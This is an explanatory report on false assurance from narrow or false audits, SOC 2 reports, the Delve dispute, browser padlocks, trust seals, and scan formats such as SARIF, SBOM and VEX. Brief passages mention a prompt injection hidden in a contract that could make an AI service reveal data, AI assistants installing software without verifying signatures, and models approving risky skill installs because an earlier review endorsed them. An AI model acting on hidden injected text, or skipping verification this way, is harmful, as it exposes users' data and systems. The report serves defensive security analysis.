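HireVue has since commissioned other audits. In April 2021 it announced that Landers Workforce Science had found that it "reaches or exceeds industry standards" for building such assessments (HireVue, 2021). In January 2023 DCI Consulting Group began auditing its algorithms for bias by race, gender and the two combined, across several job levels and uses. The DCI audit's scope included a broader set of cases than ORCAA's, but a narrower question than ORCAA's interviews had covered.

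New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected the 116 published audits they could find under the law, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A legal requirement can make audits more uniform, but Gerchick et al. note that even some of the auditors don't consider these audits holistic evaluations.

An audit of the vendor also can't determine how each employer uses the scores. Under US regulators' "four-fifths rule", one group's pass rate should be at least 0.8 times the other's. In ORCAA's illustration, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.93. Suppose another employer uses the same scores but sets a higher cutoff, which only 10% of men pass. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about 7.6% of women would pass, and the ratio would fall to 0.76 without any change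 to the algorithm.

HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) places responsibility for hiring decisions on employers, who configure the platform. Candidates who want to challenge a decision have to go to the employer. An employer that relied on HireVue's audit alone would therefore have no evidence about the effect of the cutoff it set.

### How a SOC 2 report works

ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about data security rather than investigating it, noting that HireVue had undergone a SOC 2 audit, among others, and that cybersecurity was outside ORCAA's expertise. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Large companies and governments often ask for one before they buy, so it can decide who wins a contract, as Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*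 explains.

The company's management describes its system and the controls that protect it, such as closing an employee's account on their last day. Management also signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor tests the controls and writes an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year.

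All SOC 2 reports cover security. Management can add availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). The auditor's opinion can be favourable even if some controls failed their tests, so a customer also needs to read the test results. These may include controls the auditor couldn't test because the event that triggers them never happened.

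#### Suppliers inside and outside the audit

Most software companies depend on other companies for part of their security. Under the carve-out method, management names the supplier's service and the kinds of controls it expects the supplier to have. The auditor does not test those controls but can test how the company monitors the supplier. Under the inclusive method, management describes the supplier's relevant controls, the supplier signs its own statement about them, and the auditor tests them.

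ClauseCheck, a fictional company, sells an AI service that reviews contracts. It stores the contracts with a cloud host and sends their text to a model provider. Its Type 2 report covers security from January to June 2026 and carves out both suppliers. In October, a law firm is deciding whether to use the service.

| The law firm's question | What ClauseCheck's report can show | What the firm still has to check |
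|---|---|---|
| Can ClauseCheck's staff open our contracts? | Its access controls and how they performed in tests | Failed tests, and changes since June |
| Can the cloud host's staff copy them? | That ClauseCheck relies on the host to prevent this | The host's own report, and whether it covers the services ClauseCheck uses |
| Does the model provider keep the text or train on it? | At most, how ClauseCheck monitors the provider | The provider's report and terms, and ClauseCheck's account settings |
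| Could text hidden in a contract make the model reveal data? | Little, unless management listed a control for this | Security tests of the AI service itself |
| Are the reviews accurate? | Nothing, because the audit covers only security | Tests on contracts like the firm's own |

The reports may also cover different dates. If the model provider's latest report ended in March, the law firm has no audit evidence about the provider for April to June, even though ClauseCheck's report covers those months. The provider may also rent its computers from a cloud company and exclude that company's controls from its own report, so the firm could need a fourth report to cover every company that handles its data. ClauseCheck's report will probably also list controls that customers must operate, such as removing the accounts of lawyers who leave.

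Under the inclusive method, one document would cover more of these questions, but a model provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to let in an auditor from each one. It makes more sense for the provider to pay for one thorough audit and share the report. The carve-out is therefore usually reasonable, if somebody also reads the provider's report.

### The dispute over Delve

Delve sells software that collects evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits, and promises to make the process much faster. In March 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused it of fraud.

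#### The allegations

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms signed the reports without real checks. It also alleges that Delve gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The group describes itself as people from several of Delve's client companies. Its main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports.

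Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Corporate Compliance Insights summarises the allegation as 493 "nearly identical" reports, but a shared sentence is weaker evidence than nearly identical reports would be, because honest auditors and their clients also use templates.

In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor concluded that a control on deleting former customers' data could not be tested because no customer had left during the period. Even if each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 700 billion. Some draft reports contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business.

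A draft can change before an auditor signs it, so the leaked drafts need to be compared with the final reports. DeepDelver compared drafts with final versions that clients had published and reports that the text was the same, apart from the auditor's signature in one example. If that holds across the leak, it is strong evidence that the auditors did not write their own conclusions.

DeepDelver alleges that a client's report included a claim that the audit covered availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but listed tests only for security. Anyone with the full report could check this by comparing the claim with the tests.

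#### Delve's reply

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording to standard controls and to templates supplied by auditors. It says the board minutes are also templates, which customers are responsible for correcting.

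Delve says customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. The two sides therefore agree that drafts came first, but disagree about whether the auditors then did any work that could have changed the conclusions.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that in a video on 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, was more apologetic in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He did not admit fraud, but wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards.

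#### What is established

Kaushik confirmed the leak in an email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces. He said that a document with links to draft audit reports had been publicly accessible, and assured clients that their reports were still valid. Delve has separated from Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. The Tech describes this as a removal, while Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called it "parting ways".

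Delve has lost at least one AI customer, LiteLLM, whose library attackers compromised after the Trivy breach. LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certification through a competitor and find its own auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. The attack on LiteLLM is poor evidence about Delve, because a company with a sound SOC 2 report can still be attacked through a dependency.

Carl Mayes, a vice president at the AICPA, said that some accounting firms lean "too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without using their own judgment, as quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. He was speaking about the industry, and his remark does not confirm DeepDelver's allegations about Delve.

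None of these facts settles whether the auditors tested the controls before they signed. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should record what they examined and when.

### Narrow audits and false ones

ORCAA's audit was narrow, but its report disclosed the limits. If DeepDelver is right, the reports on Delve's clients were false because they described tests that nobody had performed. A careful reader can usually find what a narrow audit left out and fill the gap with other evidence, but close reading may not expose a false report, which may describe a broad scope and flawless results.

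A favourable result from a narrow audit is some evidence about the part it covered, so it should somewhat lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem there. A favourable opinion from an auditor who would have signed regardless of the evidence should not change that estimate.

Comparing reports is one way to detect a false one. The law-firm blog Workplace Privacy Report advises customers to be curious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents. A customer with a single report can't see such a pattern, and SOC 2 reports are normally confidential, but the leak made the comparison possible.

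DeepDelver also writes that their company found quite a few large customers "won't even look at your report". Stricter customers asked for the results of a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into the system. The company had never had one, and it lost several deals. This is one anonymous company's experience, but it suggests that some buyers are satisfied if a report exists.

Such buyers can overestimate even an honest audit. The report from a software scan may not disclose what the scan skipped, as when OpenClaw's audit skips third-party packages without a warning. An auditor's report normally states its scope, so the overstatement tends to come later, when a badge or press release replaces the report. A badge has no room to mention that the audit excluded a model provider or covered a period that ended in June.

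#### The auditors' defence

Auditors can fairly argue that every audit needs a limited scope. ORCAA might never have finished auditing all of HireVue's assessments for every employer and job, and focusing on one hard case let it ask detailed questions. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing firm, told VentureBeat that an audit is "just a report" and won't identify every problem.

ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, linked the complaints about HireVue's publicity to the lack of legal standards. He suggested requiring companies to disclose audits of their algorithms, much as listed companies disclose their accounts. Ryan Carrier, who runs the certification body ForHumanity, was harsher, telling HR Brew in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without common standards, reports like HireVue's are "a consulting gig" rather than audits.

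Carrier's objection is partly about the name, since ORCAA's interviews found problems and led to changes. ORCAA had good reason to study only one case, because an audit needs limits. That need does little to justify HireVue's calling the case representative, since ORCAA had already given the company more accurate wording.

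## The browser padlock and website trust seals: how people read a safety mark

HireVue's press release obscured a limit that its auditors had stated in writing. The effect of a safety mark, such as an icon or a badge, also depends heavily on what people already believe it means. The best evidence comes from studies of two marks used for websites, the browser padlock and paid trust seals.

### What the padlock certified

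For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any website that used HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for web pages. The padlock meant that nobody else on the network could read or change the data sent between the browser and the site named in the address bar, but it didn't mean that the site's owner was honest. A criminal could register an address such as `my-bank-login.example`, get a certificate for it, and receive victims' passwords over an encrypted connection.

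### What people took it to mean

Three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the US for *It builds trust with the customers*. Participants rated how trustworthy and secure an unfamiliar online shop seemed from a picture, then saw the padlock and chose every meaning they thought it had from a list. Most (74%) chose "The website is secure", the most popular answer. The correct answer, that the connection is secure, came second at 70%, and 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data.

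Only 11% chose the correct answer and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, and 30% didn't choose it at all.

The 11% is a strict measure, because some people who also ticked "the website is secure" may have had only the connection in mind. The 51% is clearer evidence of a mistake, because fake sites had padlocks too. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues' slides on the study cite a security company's figure that 82.7% of phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away information, used certificates in early 2021. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports even less understanding in a UK survey, where only 5% of adults knew what the padlock signified.

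#### The effect on decisions

A wrong belief about an icon matters only if it changes what people do. The researchers randomly showed participants the shop with the padlock, with a "tune" icon (a pair of sliders), or with no icon:

| Icon shown | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would probably continue with the order | Clicked there for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% | 74% | 50% |
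| Tune icon | 23% | 53% | 40% |
| No icon | 26% | 50% | 16% |

The padlock clearly made people more willing to buy, at least in a survey. But the participants were used to seeing one, and some took its absence as a warning. The padlock might have had less effect on people who did not expect one.

Among participants who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Both groups saw the same icon, so the difference is close to a direct measurement of false assurance. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people who misunderstand the padlock may also be more trusting in general.

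Von Zezschwitz and colleagues say that people probably think about the padlock less when they are actually shopping. They cite an earlier study of simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password even when the padlock was missing. In another study they cite, people were more likely to enter passwords on phishing sites that showed signs of HTTPS. Many people may therefore pay no attention to the padlock, while some who notice it trust it too much.

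### Why Google replaced it

Google had already tried to find a clearer icon. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's existing icons, then tested forty candidates and proposed three.

Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2 May 2023) that it would replace the padlock with the tune icon. It cited the 11% figure and noted that the FBI and other organisations warn that the padlock does not show a website is safe, as Thurrott reported. It also called the padlock "a remnant of an era where HTTPS was uncommon" (quoted by Chrome Unboxed). Once nearly every site had a padlock, it no longer helped people tell sites apart.

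Google chose the tune icon partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'" and looks easier to click, according to Helme's *It's been a really long time coming*. In the survey, though, fewer people clicked it than clicked the padlock. The survey predates the change, and there seems to be no published test of how people have read the icon since Chrome adopted it.

Survey participants also saw a longer explanation in the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon. The panel states that the connection is secure. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing and seen the tune icon instead, the share willing to order rose from 21% to 78%.

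The researchers describe this as reassurance, and the shop in the study was legitimate. But the panel would have shown the same message for a fraudulent shop with HTTPS. Many participants treated an accurate statement about the connection as a reason to trust the shop, so precise wording alone doesn't prevent people from reading too much into a result.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

Browsers showed a padlock for any site with a valid certificate. Websites could also buy a trust seal, a badge from an outside organisation that vouched for them. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on sites' own accounts of their privacy practices.

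In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with seals deserved more trust. For about half a million of the most visited websites, he compared the lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

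| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer most attracts the people its provider least wants. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good ones to buy generous car insurance. Similarly, a dubious site gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, dubious sites will be more likely to have one.

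Edelman shows that a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

If all visitors had known that the TRUSTe seal was unreliable, no site would have paid for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because some visitors were slow to learn this. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, which may have helped later members. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were, including less popular sites.

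BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and Edelman considers its seal mildly informative, but the evidence is thin. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate, and that difference could be chance. Edelman writes that the seal's advantage held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads too, but his table shows a negative estimate for those sites, which is also not statistically significant.

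#### Objections to the study

A site with no sign-up form can't fail a junk-mail test, so the comparison might have made complicated sites look worse. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads, and the TRUSTe result remained statistically significant. It also held when he controlled for site popularity. The data don't show why the sites with seals were worse. Some may have lowered their standards after TRUSTe certified them, which would be a different problem from adverse selection.

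TRUSTe (2006), responding to an earlier version of the study, said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named had left the programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two had held seals for at least 8 and 13 months, and that the mistaken listing had lasted at least 17 months. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

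TRUSTe's point about privacy was fair, since its seal covered how a site handled personal data, while SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and unwanted software. But a commenter on TRUSTe's reply said that the company rejected complaints about software as outside its scope, and that its website didn't explain this limit. Visitors could easily have expected the seal to cover software. Edelman assumed that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good business practice, but he didn't test this.

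According to a complaint by the FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, TRUSTe skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

Adverse selection matters less for a registry that scans every skill automatically, because authors don't decide whether their skills are scanned. It could matter more for SOC 2 reports, where a company chooses its auditor and a company with weak security has the most reason to choose a lenient one.

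### Confidence in AI-written code

A 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues is often cited as evidence that AI makes programmers overconfident. It involved 47 students and professionals, some of whom used an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Later studies have not clearly repeated this result.

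In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks: setting up an encrypted connection and letting a program read a user's Gmail account. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and the other without AI. None of the code was fully secure, although the developers knew the researchers would assess its security.

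Most participants nevertheless believed they had solved the tasks securely. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it was not statistically significant. More notably, developers were overconfident even without AI.

A larger experiment, by contrast, found higher average security scores with AI. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had developers build part of a website with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The 138 working solutions averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5 for security, respectively. These differences weren't statistically significant either, but they don't support the idea that AI made the code worse. The study also found no significant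 difference between trust in the free version of Gemini and trust in the paid one.

Some of its participants did describe misplaced trust. One trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to judge it. Others checked the code closely, and one called blind trust unsafe.

Knowing about a risk doesn't always lead developers to act on it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and watched them code with AI. None asked for security in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview.

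These studies concern AI-written code, not reports that the code is safe. A developer may trust an assistant's code but doubt a scanner, or the reverse.

### What reviewers do with an AI review

The closest experiment on automated checks is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024). They asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch and others from comments written by ChatGPT. In a third group, the starting comments covered every planted problem, and the developers believed an AI had written them.

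ChatGPT's comments covered an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from those comments reported a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers who reviewed from scratch. They kept 89% of the comments and tended to stay near the lines those comments covered. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the reviews done from scratch.

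Average confidence was 3.7 out of 5 with ChatGPT's comments and 3.5 without them, which was not a significant difference. The developers searched less widely with the comments but did not report much more confidence. A survey of confidence alone could miss this effect, because people can rely on a tool without feeling any surer of the result.

In one review, ChatGPT reported no problems in a stopwatch program that had four planted ones. This kind of clean result is relevant here, but the study averaged two reviews per task, so probably only two people saw it. Most of the planted problems also concerned how easy the code was to maintain, not security.

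Developers worry about the same effect in daily work. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer suggested that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. This shows the concern is common, but not how often reviews get worse.

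### Developers who already distrust scanners

Developers may trust scanners too little for false assurance to be common. Abramov and Valsorda dismissed most dependency alerts as noise, and many security analysts reported frequent false positives. Developers in the *Automated Code Review In Practice* study left 26.2% of the review tool's comments unresolved or marked them "Won't Fix".

Public signals may also affect their choices less than one would expect. In experiments for *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers bought GitHub stars for randomly chosen Python packages and inflated the download counts of others. Neither measurably affected adoption of the packages. However, stars and downloads are signs of popularity rather than safety, and the median download count rose only from about 20 to 100. The paper acknowledges that stronger manipulation might have worked.

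A developer can also distrust a scanner's warnings but trust its clean results. After dismissing fifty false alarms, a developer may conclude that the scanner flags everything, and so feel safe when it flags nothing. The reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study spent time checking the comments they received but found few problems beyond them. No experiment described here compared the same developers' trust in a scanner's warnings and in its clean results, so it's unclear how common this pattern is.

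### Badges on agent skills

No published study seems to have measured how people read security badges on agent skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a large study of vulnerabilities in skills, lists user studies of trust as future work.

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) comes closest, with a user study about MCP servers, programs that connect AI agents to outside tools. In the study, 80% of participants thought the platforms listing these servers should act as security gatekeepers, but people can think this without believing that anyone has checked the servers. The paper also argues that a platform can make users more trusting and less alert.

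The claim that partial scans of skills give users misplaced confidence therefore rests on analogy. The padlock is a reasonable comparison because "SAFE" on a skills.sh page is a stronger claim than a padlock, and a hurried user may read no further. But the skills.sh page has an explanation below the result, and its users probably know more about software than the average shopper. The padlock research makes some misreading likely but doesn't show how much to expect.

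Sometimes no person reads the mark, because an AI agent chooses and installs the software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials in which an assistant had to install research software. Most copies of the software came with evidence of its origin, such as a digital signature or a list of components, and some of the signatures were from the wrong issuer. The assistant opened some of this evidence before installing in only nine trials, and it never verified any.

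A plain statement can have much more influence. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found that AI models approved risky skill installations far more often when an earlier review had endorsed the skill.

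## Report formats that state what was not checked

A "SAFE" badge has no room for a list of skipped files, but the data behind it can include one. Several standard formats already have fields for unchecked material and for findings that someone chose to hide. These fields help users only if scanners fill them in and registries display them.

### SARIF, the common format for scan results

Many code scanners can save their results in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF). The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1.0 in March 2020, and its *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023) corrected mistakes without changing what a scanner must do to comply. In *Ballot closed*, David (2025) told the SARIF committee that version 3.0 would follow once version 2.2 was finished. Late that year, a member was still asking in the OASIS thread *No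 meeting today, sorry* (2025) what 2.2 needed to resolve.

#### Failed scans and empty results

A SARIF log keeps a scanner's findings in a list called `results`. According to OASIS, an empty list means the scanner ran and detected nothing. If the scanner never started its analysis, the list must be absent or have the value `null`. A display that treated `null` as zero findings would show a clean result for a scan that never happened.

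A log that describes how the scanner ran must also include the true-or-false field `executionSuccessful`, because a program's exit code can be ambiguous. In one of OASIS's examples, a scanner runs successfully but returns 1, which often signals an error, to indicate that it found problems in the code it scanned.

The scanner can list its own problems under `toolExecutionNotifications`. For example, it might report that one check crashed, turn off that check and continue with the others. A notification at the "error" level means the run failed, and programs that read the log must not assume that a failed run's findings are complete. A separate list covers configuration problems, such as a folder the scanner had no permission to read.

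OASIS recommends displaying at least error-level notifications. If a scanner reports a skipped file as a warning, the log will be accurate, but the user may never see the warning.

#### Six kinds of result

Each result can also have a kind:

| Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `pass` | The scanner applied the rule and found no problem |
| `fail` | The scanner applied the rule and found a problem |
| `open` | The scanner applied the rule but had too little information to decide |
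| `notApplicable` | The scanner did not apply the rule, because the rule doesn't concern this item |
| `review` | A person needs to decide whether there is a problem |
| `informational` | The result is a fact about the item, not a problem |

A rule for 32-bit programs gives `notApplicable` for a 64-bit program. A tool that tries to prove code correct gives `open` when it can prove the code neither correct nor incorrect.

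These distinctions would remove much of the ambiguity of a clean result if scanners used them all, but many scanners list only problems. In such a log, a rule that passed looks the same as one that never ran. The log doesn't have to list every rule either, so a scanner with hundreds of rules may describe only the two that the code broke.

None of the six result kinds fits a skipped file. `notApplicable` would be wrong because the rules may well apply to that file, and `open` would be wrong because the scanner never ran them on it. The scanner has to report the skipped file as a notification.

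#### Suppressed findings

A suppressed finding can stay in the log with details of its suppression:

- `kind` is `inSource` for a suppression in the code itself, such as a comment, and `external` for one in a separate store, such as a database.
- `status` is `accepted`, `underReview` or `rejected`.
- `justification` is a free-text reason.

The status lets a display keep a finding visible while a team discusses whether to hide it. OASIS had audits in mind, since some teams have to show that they either fixed each required finding or decided not to. But the status and the reason are both optional, and the format has no standard field for the person responsible or for an expiry date.

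OASIS also notes that development tools typically leave suppressed findings out of error lists and bug counts. Keeping these findings in the log therefore helps only people who open the log or use software that shows them.

#### How tools use the fields

GitHub's *About SARIF output* documents how its scanner CodeQL records suppressions. Other tools have recorded them less well. In an undated report on GitHub, a SpotBugs user had suppressed one warning and given a reason. The check passed, but the SARIF log recorded the scan as failed and omitted the reason.

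Semgrep publishes a sample log in which `executionSuccessful` is true and the list of notifications is empty. These values show that the scanner finished and reported no trouble, but not that it read everything. They would be the same if the scanner had skipped a folder by design and not reported it.

SARIF labels a finding `absent` if an earlier scan detected it and the current one did not, and OASIS suggests that a tracking system might respond by marking the issue as resolved. That is sensible if both scans covered the same files, but if the current scan skipped the file containing the finding, the system could close an issue that nobody had fixed.

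### Bills of materials and their known unknowns

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, including the packages it depends on. A SARIF log is poorly suited to recording these dependencies.

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM's author had to list at least the top-level dependencies and identify "known unknowns" where the list was incomplete. Otherwise, a component with no dependencies would look the same as one whose dependencies the author had never investigated. Readers were to assume a list was incomplete unless its author stated otherwise.

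The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced that guidance with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries. According to ExecutiveGov, an SBOM should now cover all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. FOSSA's *CISA releases 2026 minimum SBOM elements* quotes the document's next sentence as "There is no minimum depth." This means that the SBOM's author should follow the dependencies all the way down, not that the author may stop anywhere.

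The section on known unknowns has also changed and now requires authors to distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. A customer can ask for withheld information under a confidentiality agreement, but if the author doesn't know what a component contains, somebody has to examine it.

A draft from CISA (2025) proposed that anyone listing a program's components also name the tool they used and the context in which they made the list. The context matters because a list made from source code may miss components added when the program is built.

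FOSSA, which sells SBOM software, says the aim of full coverage is that a customer should be able to conclude a product is unaffected if a vulnerable component isn't in its SBOM. That conclusion is reliable only if the SBOM is accurate and complete, and TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the minimum elements don't include a check for either.

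#### Labels in CycloneDX

CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM format, lets an author label how complete each part of a list is. The main labels are:

| Label | What the author is claiming |
|---|---|
| `complete` | The author knows of no further components |
| `incomplete` | Further components exist that are not on the list |
| `unknown` | The author tried to list everything but can't tell whether anything is missing |
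| `not_specified` | Nothing |

The `incomplete` label has narrower versions, such as one for lists that lack only third-party components. An author can also label a component's contents separately from its dependencies, so a skill's author could mark the skill's own files as `complete` and its dependencies as `unknown`.

A scanner can measure its coverage against a component list correctly labeled `complete`, but the label doesn't mean that anyone has scanned the components.

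### VEX statements as suppressions

When a scanner matches an SBOM against known vulnerabilities, the supplier can use VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements to say which matches don't matter. Each statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation.

A supplier that chooses "not affected" has to explain why. The standard reasons are that the component isn't in the product, the vulnerable code isn't in the product, the product never runs that code, an attacker can't control that code, or the product already protects against the attack. These reasons are more useful than a free-text note because each is a claim somebody else could test.

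Suppose a company sells a photo-printing program that includes an image library with a known flaw in its TIFF reader. The program accepts only JPEG files. The company correctly publishes a "not affected" statement because the program never runs the vulnerable code, and its customers' scanners stop showing the alert. The next version of the program accepts TIFF files. If the statement covers all versions, or if someone copies it forward without checking, the scanners will keep suppressing the alert even though attackers can now use the flaw.

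This is the same failure as an outdated `# nosec` comment, but the VEX statement can do more damage because it hides the problem from every customer whose scanner applies it, rather than in a single project. Those customers may not have the source code to check the claim. Some suppliers may also take the reason from a reachability tool, and if the tool misses a call to the vulnerable code, they will officially state that the product is safe.

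A supplier can reduce the risk of false assurance by naming exact versions in each statement. Scanners can move suppressed findings to a separate list with the supplier's name and reason, instead of deleting them. A finding that is still "under investigation" should remain visible.

#### Whether tools agree

VEX works best if a customer gets the same answer from any scanner. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova and Ekstedt (2025) ran several scanners that support VEX on the same container images, which are programs packaged with the software they need. They found little overlap between the scanners' lists of vulnerabilities, and mostly could not explain why through further experiments.

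This suggests that if scanners disagree about which vulnerabilities a product contains, VEX statements written to address one scanner's findings may leave many of another's unaddressed. That problem arises before the scanners process any statements. This was not a direct test of whether two scanners treat the same VEX statement alike.

### What a registry could show

GitHub's tool status page for code scanning already covers some of these points. It shows whether each scanner is working and reports errors and warnings. For CodeQL, it also gives the percentage of files scanned in each language, and users can download the details. A developer who sees that CodeQL scanned 60% of a project's Java files has a reason to find out why the rest weren't scanned.

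The page is for a project's maintainers, not for people deciding whether to install the project. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show each scanner's origin, scope and version, and any results it could not determine, instead of combining everything into one badge. They also suggest showing which version of a skill a review covered, when the review took place, and whether the result came from a check of the listing's details, an automated scan or a human review.

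In their data, about 5% of ClawHub's listings lacked a usable result from at least one of the three scanners, and a single badge that counted missing results as clean would hide all of those gaps. The language model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious", so using the same red badge for both labels would make nearly all of those skills look worse than the scanner rated them.

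In another part of the study, Xiong and Zhang followed their own advice when they searched each skill's text for signs that it needed powerful permissions. They could not properly read the text of 851 skills, so they recorded those skills' permissions as unknown rather than absent. They recommend that registries do the same and send such skills to a separate queue until somebody supplies the missing evidence.

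These recommendations follow reasonably from the measurements, but Xiong and Zhang did not build the display or test it with users. A registry would also need to show which findings somebody has suppressed and what the skill will fetch later, because a scanner can return a definite result without covering either. Some of this is already practical, since OpenClaw warns users when a scan is truncated and notifies them when suppressions are active.

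### One scan shown three ways

A hypothetical skill, `receipt-sorter`, downloads receipts from a user's email and enters them in a spreadsheet. It has five files. On 1 December 2026 a scanner reads four of them and skips the fifth, a compiled program that extracts text from photos. The skill also installs two packages when it runs, which the scanner doesn't fetch. The scanner reports one problem, that a script sends a stored email password over the network. A reviewer at the registry accepts this because the skill has to log in to the user's mail server.

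A registry could show the result as a badge:

> SAFE: 0 issues

The zero is correct if it counts only active findings, but "SAFE" is not justified. The scan produced no evidence about the compiled program or the two packages, any of which could steal the password.

A one-line summary takes up only a little more space:

> No active findings in 4 files. Not checked: 1 program, 2 packages. 1 finding accepted until 1 March 2027.

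A user who reads this knows that the scan was partial and that somebody has made a decision about a finding. The full record would be one click away:

| Item | What the scanner did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `SKILL.md`, `sort.py`, `categories.json` | Read in full | No findings |
| `fetch_mail.py` | Read in full | 1 finding, suppressed: sends a stored password over the network |
| `read-photo` (compiled program) | Skipped, because the scanner can't read this file type | Unknown |
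| `img-clean` (newest version) | Did not fetch | Unknown |
| `sheet-export` (version 4.1) | Did not fetch | Unknown |

The record would also identify the scanner's version, the date, the checks it ran and the exact version of the skill. For the suppression, it would give these details:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The skill uses the password only to log in to the user's own mail server |
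| Owner | Priya Nair, registry reviewer |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or when `fetch_mail.py` changes |

The second condition for expiry matters more than the date. If the skill's author changes the script next week to send the password somewhere else, the finding should come back immediately. The drawback is that correcting a spelling mistake would also bring it back, and the reviewer would have to look again.

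#### Storing the record in SARIF

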